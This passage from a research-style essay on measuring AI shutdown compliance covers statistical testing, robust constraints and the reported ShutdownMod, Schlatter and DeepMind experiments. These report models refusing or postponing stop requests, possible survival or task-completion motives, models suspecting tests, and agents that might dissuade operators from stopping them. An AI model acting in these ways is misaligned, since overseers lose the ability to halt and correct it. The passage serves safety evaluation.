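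The individual tests are unbiased, and the average result across all 1,000 policies will be very close to 0.90. The error comes from keeping only the policies that did well, which is an example of the "optimizer's curse". Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the curse affects the obvious way of choosing a safe policy, which is to estimate every candidate's risk and take the most heavily optimised one that still looks safe. That procedure favours candidates whose risk was underestimated.

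The ordinary objective can make this worse. Suppose ten of the 1,000 policies maintain the stop link properly and shut down with probability 0.99, while the other 990 skimp on maintenance to move more boxes and shut down with probability 0.90. About nine of the reliable policies pass the test, along with about 33 of the others. A company that picked a passing policy at random would get a reliable one about a fifth of the time. An optimiser would never pick a reliable one, because it chooses the policy that moves the most boxes. A faulty objective can therefore favour policies that only appear to comply, even though it can't change which ones do.

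Prinster and colleagues' remedy starts from a policy the designer already knows to be safe. It limits the new policy's probability of taking any action to a set multiple of the safe policy's. If the safe warehouse policy delegates on 1% of shifts and the limit is 5, the new policy can delegate on at most 5%. The method uses the safe policy's record to estimate the risk at each limit, loosening the limit step by step from the most cautious one rather than starting from the most profitable. The guarantee covers the average risk, so shutdown could still fail nearly always in a few situations. It also assumes the environment stays the same.

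### Testing on data the optimiser has not used

A simpler protection is to test the chosen policy again on fresh trials. If the company repeats the 50 tests on its 34 survivors, all but about one will fail. With 300 fresh trials and the same 98% standard, a policy with a true probability of 0.90 has less than a one in ten million chance of passing. The optimiser can know which situations the test will use, as long as it doesn't see the results. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) imposes this restriction on policy learning and finds that it is enough to avoid the bias during evaluation.

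In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) build such a test into the training of language models. Their method splits the data in two. It uses one part to train the model to be as helpful as possible, subject to a limit on harmful answers. This limit is deliberately stricter than the real one, because repeated checks against the same data make a model look safer than it is. The method then uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on harm. If that bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. This result gives the designer similar information to an empty set of permitted actions in Åslund and Carey's procedure, but here the reason may just be too little data.

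The guarantee covers harm as scored by a second trained model, so it is only as reliable as those scores. A shutdown test could be more direct, since a company can count how often the system stops.

Fresh trials protect the company only if it keeps count of its attempts. Suppose it retrains after each failed test and runs 50 new trials on the retrained policy, but the true probability of shutdown stays at 0.90. After 20 attempts, there is about an even chance that at least one of the policies has passed.

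### Requiring the threshold under every plausible model

Designers can also build their uncertainty into the constraint. An ordinary Markov decision process requires exact transition probabilities. In a robust one, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain, the designer specifies a set of possible values instead. ("Robust" has its usual meaning here, not Åslund and Carey's.) A robust constrained decision process adds thresholds that the policy must meet under every model in the set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines the problem, which in simplified notation is

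maximise min_P V₀(π, P), subject to min_P Vᵢ(π, P) ≥ dᵢ for every constraint i

Here P ranges over the plausible models, V₀ is the expected total for the task, Vᵢ is the expected total for constraint i, and dᵢ is its threshold. The formula also uses the worst case for the task score. If the objective may be wrong anyway, a designer might reasonably apply the worst case only to the shutdown constraint.

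Suppose tests leave the warehouse designer with these ranges:

| Action | Ordinary score | Plausible shutdown probability |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1.00 |
| Maintain | 6 | 0.96 to 0.995 |
| Delegate | 9 | 0.45 to 0.96 |

With a threshold of 0.95, a designer who used the most favourable model would let the agent delegate. The robust constraint rules out delegation because 0.45 is below the threshold, so the agent maintains the link.

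If the range for maintenance starts at 0.94, the robust constraint removes maintenance too, so the agent idles and loses 6 points per shift, even if the true probability is 0.99. More tests may solve this problem. At 95% confidence, 59 successes without a failure are enough to support a threshold of 0.95, whereas 49 successes in 50 tests only show that the true probability is above about 0.91.

The shape of the uncertainty set also affects how much the agent has to idle. To make the calculation manageable, designers often assume that the worst case can occur separately for each state and action. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) describes this "rectangularity" assumption as allowing the worst transition at every step. Suppose the stop signal passes through two relays. On damp days the first relay works 96% of the time and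 the second always works, and on dry days the reverse is true. Shutdown then succeeds 96% of the time in any weather. A rectangular set also includes days that never happen, when both relays work only 96% of the time and shutdown succeeds about 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96). The agent would have to idle to guard against those days.

Chance constraints are a less strict alternative. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) traces them to criticism of the robust approach as restrictive. A designer might require only a 95% probability that the threshold holds, given the uncertainty about the model. If the designer thinks there is a 3% chance that maintenance falls below 0.95, the agent may maintain the link and earn its 6 points, and the company accepts that risk. Both approaches cover only the possibilities the designer thought of. If nobody considered that an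 outside process might restart itself after a stop signal, no model in the set includes it, and an optimiser may choose a policy that depends on that process.

### What a clean record proves

A system with failure rate f passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Claiming with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f requires enough clean trials to bring this probability down to 0.05. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that takes 2,995 trials. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same upper bound on the failure rate.

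| Required shutdown probability | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.98 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

If one trial fails, a claim of 0.999 requires about 4,740 trials in total. If a company retrains the system in response to the failure, it has a new policy and has to restart the count.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Biyani and colleagues' *ShutdownMod* tests show how the figures can mislead when those assumptions fail. In 3,000 tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, Grok 4.6 never refused, postponed or ignored a stop request to keep working. By the arithmetic above, its failure rate should be below 0.1%. But on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, it resisted in one of these ways in 13 of 3,000 tests, or 0.4%. The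 SWE-bench tests also came from only 50 tasks. If some tasks provoke resistance and others never do, seeing none on 50 tasks shows only that fewer than about 6% of similar tasks provoke it.

### Sending the instruction when nobody would

A log of past stop instructions covers only situations in which someone wanted the system to stop. Suppose the warehouse agent maintains its link during the day, when the manager is there to use it, and neglects it at night, so that shutdown succeeds with probability 0.99 by day and 0.10 by night. If all 3,000 instructions in the log came during the day, the logged success rate will be about 99%. If night shifts are 2% of the work, about 60 of 3,000 tests at random times would fall at night, and about 54 of those would fail.

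Tests therefore have to issue the instruction whether or not anybody would have given it, as Carey and Everitt's stronger form of obedience requires. *ShutdownMod* does this by taking a record of an agent's work, cutting it off at a randomly chosen point and inserting a stop request. Biyani and colleagues ran seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: the two benchmarks and SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. With six versions of the request and ten positions for each, they planned 63,000 tests. The models could reply by stopping, postponing, refusing or asking for a check of the request's digital signature. In separate tests without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues used one position per task and version, which made about 300 tests per model on each benchmark. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

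| Model | Stopped, check available | Resisted, check available | Stopped, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 11.7% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 8.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 1.1% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 0.3% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
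| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

The rates of stopping and resisting don't add up to 100% because some replies counted as neither, such as those that were empty or in the wrong format. The headline non-compliance rates leave these replies out. But a shutdown-compliant policy has to stop, so someone applying a threshold should use the first column. Fable 5, for example, never resisted in these tests but failed to stop in about 6% of them.

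The comparison between tests with and without the signature check also depends on the measure used. In tests without the check, Biyani and colleagues counted every reply that didn't stop as non-compliant. They report that DeepSeek's non-compliance rate was about the same with the check (8.5%) as without it (6.7%). But the model stopped much less often when the check was available, perhaps because it had trouble with the required format.

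With the check available, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol stopped at least 95% of the time on all three sources. No model reached 99% on all three. Behavior also varied widely between situations, which the averages don't show. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen resisted 3.5% of plain requests to stop and 27.5% of requests that cited a production emergency. It resisted 21.6% of requests in the first tenth of a task and 2.9% in the last tenth. By contrast, DeepSeek's resistance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6% in the first tenth to 6.1% in the last.

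These tests record a reply and never end a running process, so they wouldn't detect a helper that keeps working after the agent stops. They also can't detect an agent that prevents people from sending the shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that talked its operator out of asking would appear fully compliant. Inserting the request by hand is the right way to test obedience, but a test of vigilance has to let a person whom the agent can influence decide whether to send it.

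### Survival, task completion or unclear instructions

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down, and a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown came before every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

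These results could come from a goal of survival, a wish to finish the task, or confusion about which instruction takes priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate these explanations. The team rebuilt the maths task for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 trials in each condition. It counted a model as complying only if the model went ahead with the shutdown at once, which is a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues used.

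| Condition | A strong survival goal predicts | A strong wish to finish predicts | Unclear instructions predict | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | Resistance | Resistance | Mixed results | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice to allow it | Resistance | Resistance | More compliance | 84% |
| Clear rule that shutdown comes first | Resistance | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |
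| Clear rule, and a newer model will replace this one | More resistance | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| Request comes after the task is finished | Resistance | Compliance | Compliance | 100% |

The clear rule also told the model how to carry out the shutdown, because the model had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. The same rule eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, with 500 trials each. All three models complied every time in the last condition, which is the best test of a survival goal because shutting down no longer interferes with anything else the model was asked to do.

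Google DeepMind's team concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. This seems right for strong drives in these three models, but the trials could have missed a weak one. Every trial that threatened the model with replacement also clearly instructed it to allow shutdown, and a model might have a weak survival drive but a stronger tendency to follow instructions. A commenter on the post made the related objection that the argument about instrumental goals predicts that a model will avoid shutdown in order to finish a task, and that an instruction can outweigh this reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish the present task is narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation, and is enough to explain the results.

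Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain by unclear instructions alone, since it resisted two-thirds of the time even after the prompt had dealt with the conflict. Google DeepMind's team didn't test Grok 4, but its wording worked better than the wording from the earlier experiments on the models it did test. Grok 4 might therefore have complied more often with better wording. Thorstad adds that most of the persistent resistance came from this one model, that the task involved no serious harm, and that a single experiment is a poor basis for broad conclusions about catastrophic cases.

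*ShutdownMod* provides some evidence on the same question. On all three sources, models resisted least when the request said the task had been cancelled. Cancellation removes the reason to finish but leaves any reason to survive, so this result favours the task explanation. But the six requests also differed in other ways, including who appeared to have sent them. When resisting models gave a reason, they often said the task came first or the request looked suspicious. Some of the resistance also came from confusion. On SWE-chat, nearly half of the replies that resisted a plain request to stop accepted it in words but chose the command for postponing.

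These stated reasons can't show that a survival goal was absent. Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the replies using a fixed list of reasons that didn't include survival, so it would probably have put any mention of survival under "other". They also warn that a stated reason doesn't establish a motive.

A model that doesn't stop when told to fails a shutdown requirement whatever the cause, but knowing the cause helps predict where the next failure will be. If models resist in order to finish tasks, a company should concentrate its tests on requests that arrive just before valuable work is complete. If they resist because the instructions are unclear, it should vary the wording and check that the models know how to stop. If they resist because they have a goal of surviving, it should run tests in which stopping doesn't interrupt a task.

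### When a model suspects a test

A clean test record is less informative if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and always shuts down in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Those 300 support a failure rate below 1%, whereas all 3,000 would have supported one below 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, the record gives no information about its behaviour elsewhere.

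Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2. SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 after it, so the request made real conversations look much more like tests. Still, 0.79 is close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave a separate set of transcripts from real use. The models under test may have rated the transcripts differently.

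Suspicion of being tested may make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the real puzzle was to finish the maths despite the shutdown notice. When the prompt had told it in advance to allow shutdown, this idea appeared in 89% of the trials in which it failed to comply. Such a model might comply more often in real use than in the test. A company therefore can't correct for suspicion by subtracting a fixed amount from its results. Tests built from its own recent records, with requests in the form its operators use, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

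### Instructions in a prompt and constraints in training

In the maths tests, the researchers changed the models' behaviour by changing the prompt, without changing the trained models, as Hudson did with the transformed goal. A sentence saying that shutdown comes first is one more input to a model's policy. It may have little effect on what the model does, and whoever writes the next prompt may leave it out. Grok 4's drop from 67% to 2% after a change of wording shows how much can depend on that sentence.

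A constraint enforced in training affects which policy the company gets. The company could adapt Chittepu and colleagues' method to shutdown by replacing their measure of harmful answers with the rate of failed stops. The training data would need stop requests at random points in many tasks, under many different prompts, including some that give the agent a strong reason to continue. The company would then test the policy on tasks kept out of training. The resulting estimate would still apply only to situations like those in the data, but it would no longer depend on one well-chosen sentence.

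The published rates are also weak evidence about agents with a faulty objective. *ShutdownMod* gave its models ordinary programming tasks, and Biyani and colleagues note that a model pursuing a bad goal acquired in training might resist more. They suggest testing models deliberately trained to have such goals. A company could do the same with the warehouse agent by training one copy on an objective that badly overrates delegation and sending that copy stop requests on random shifts.
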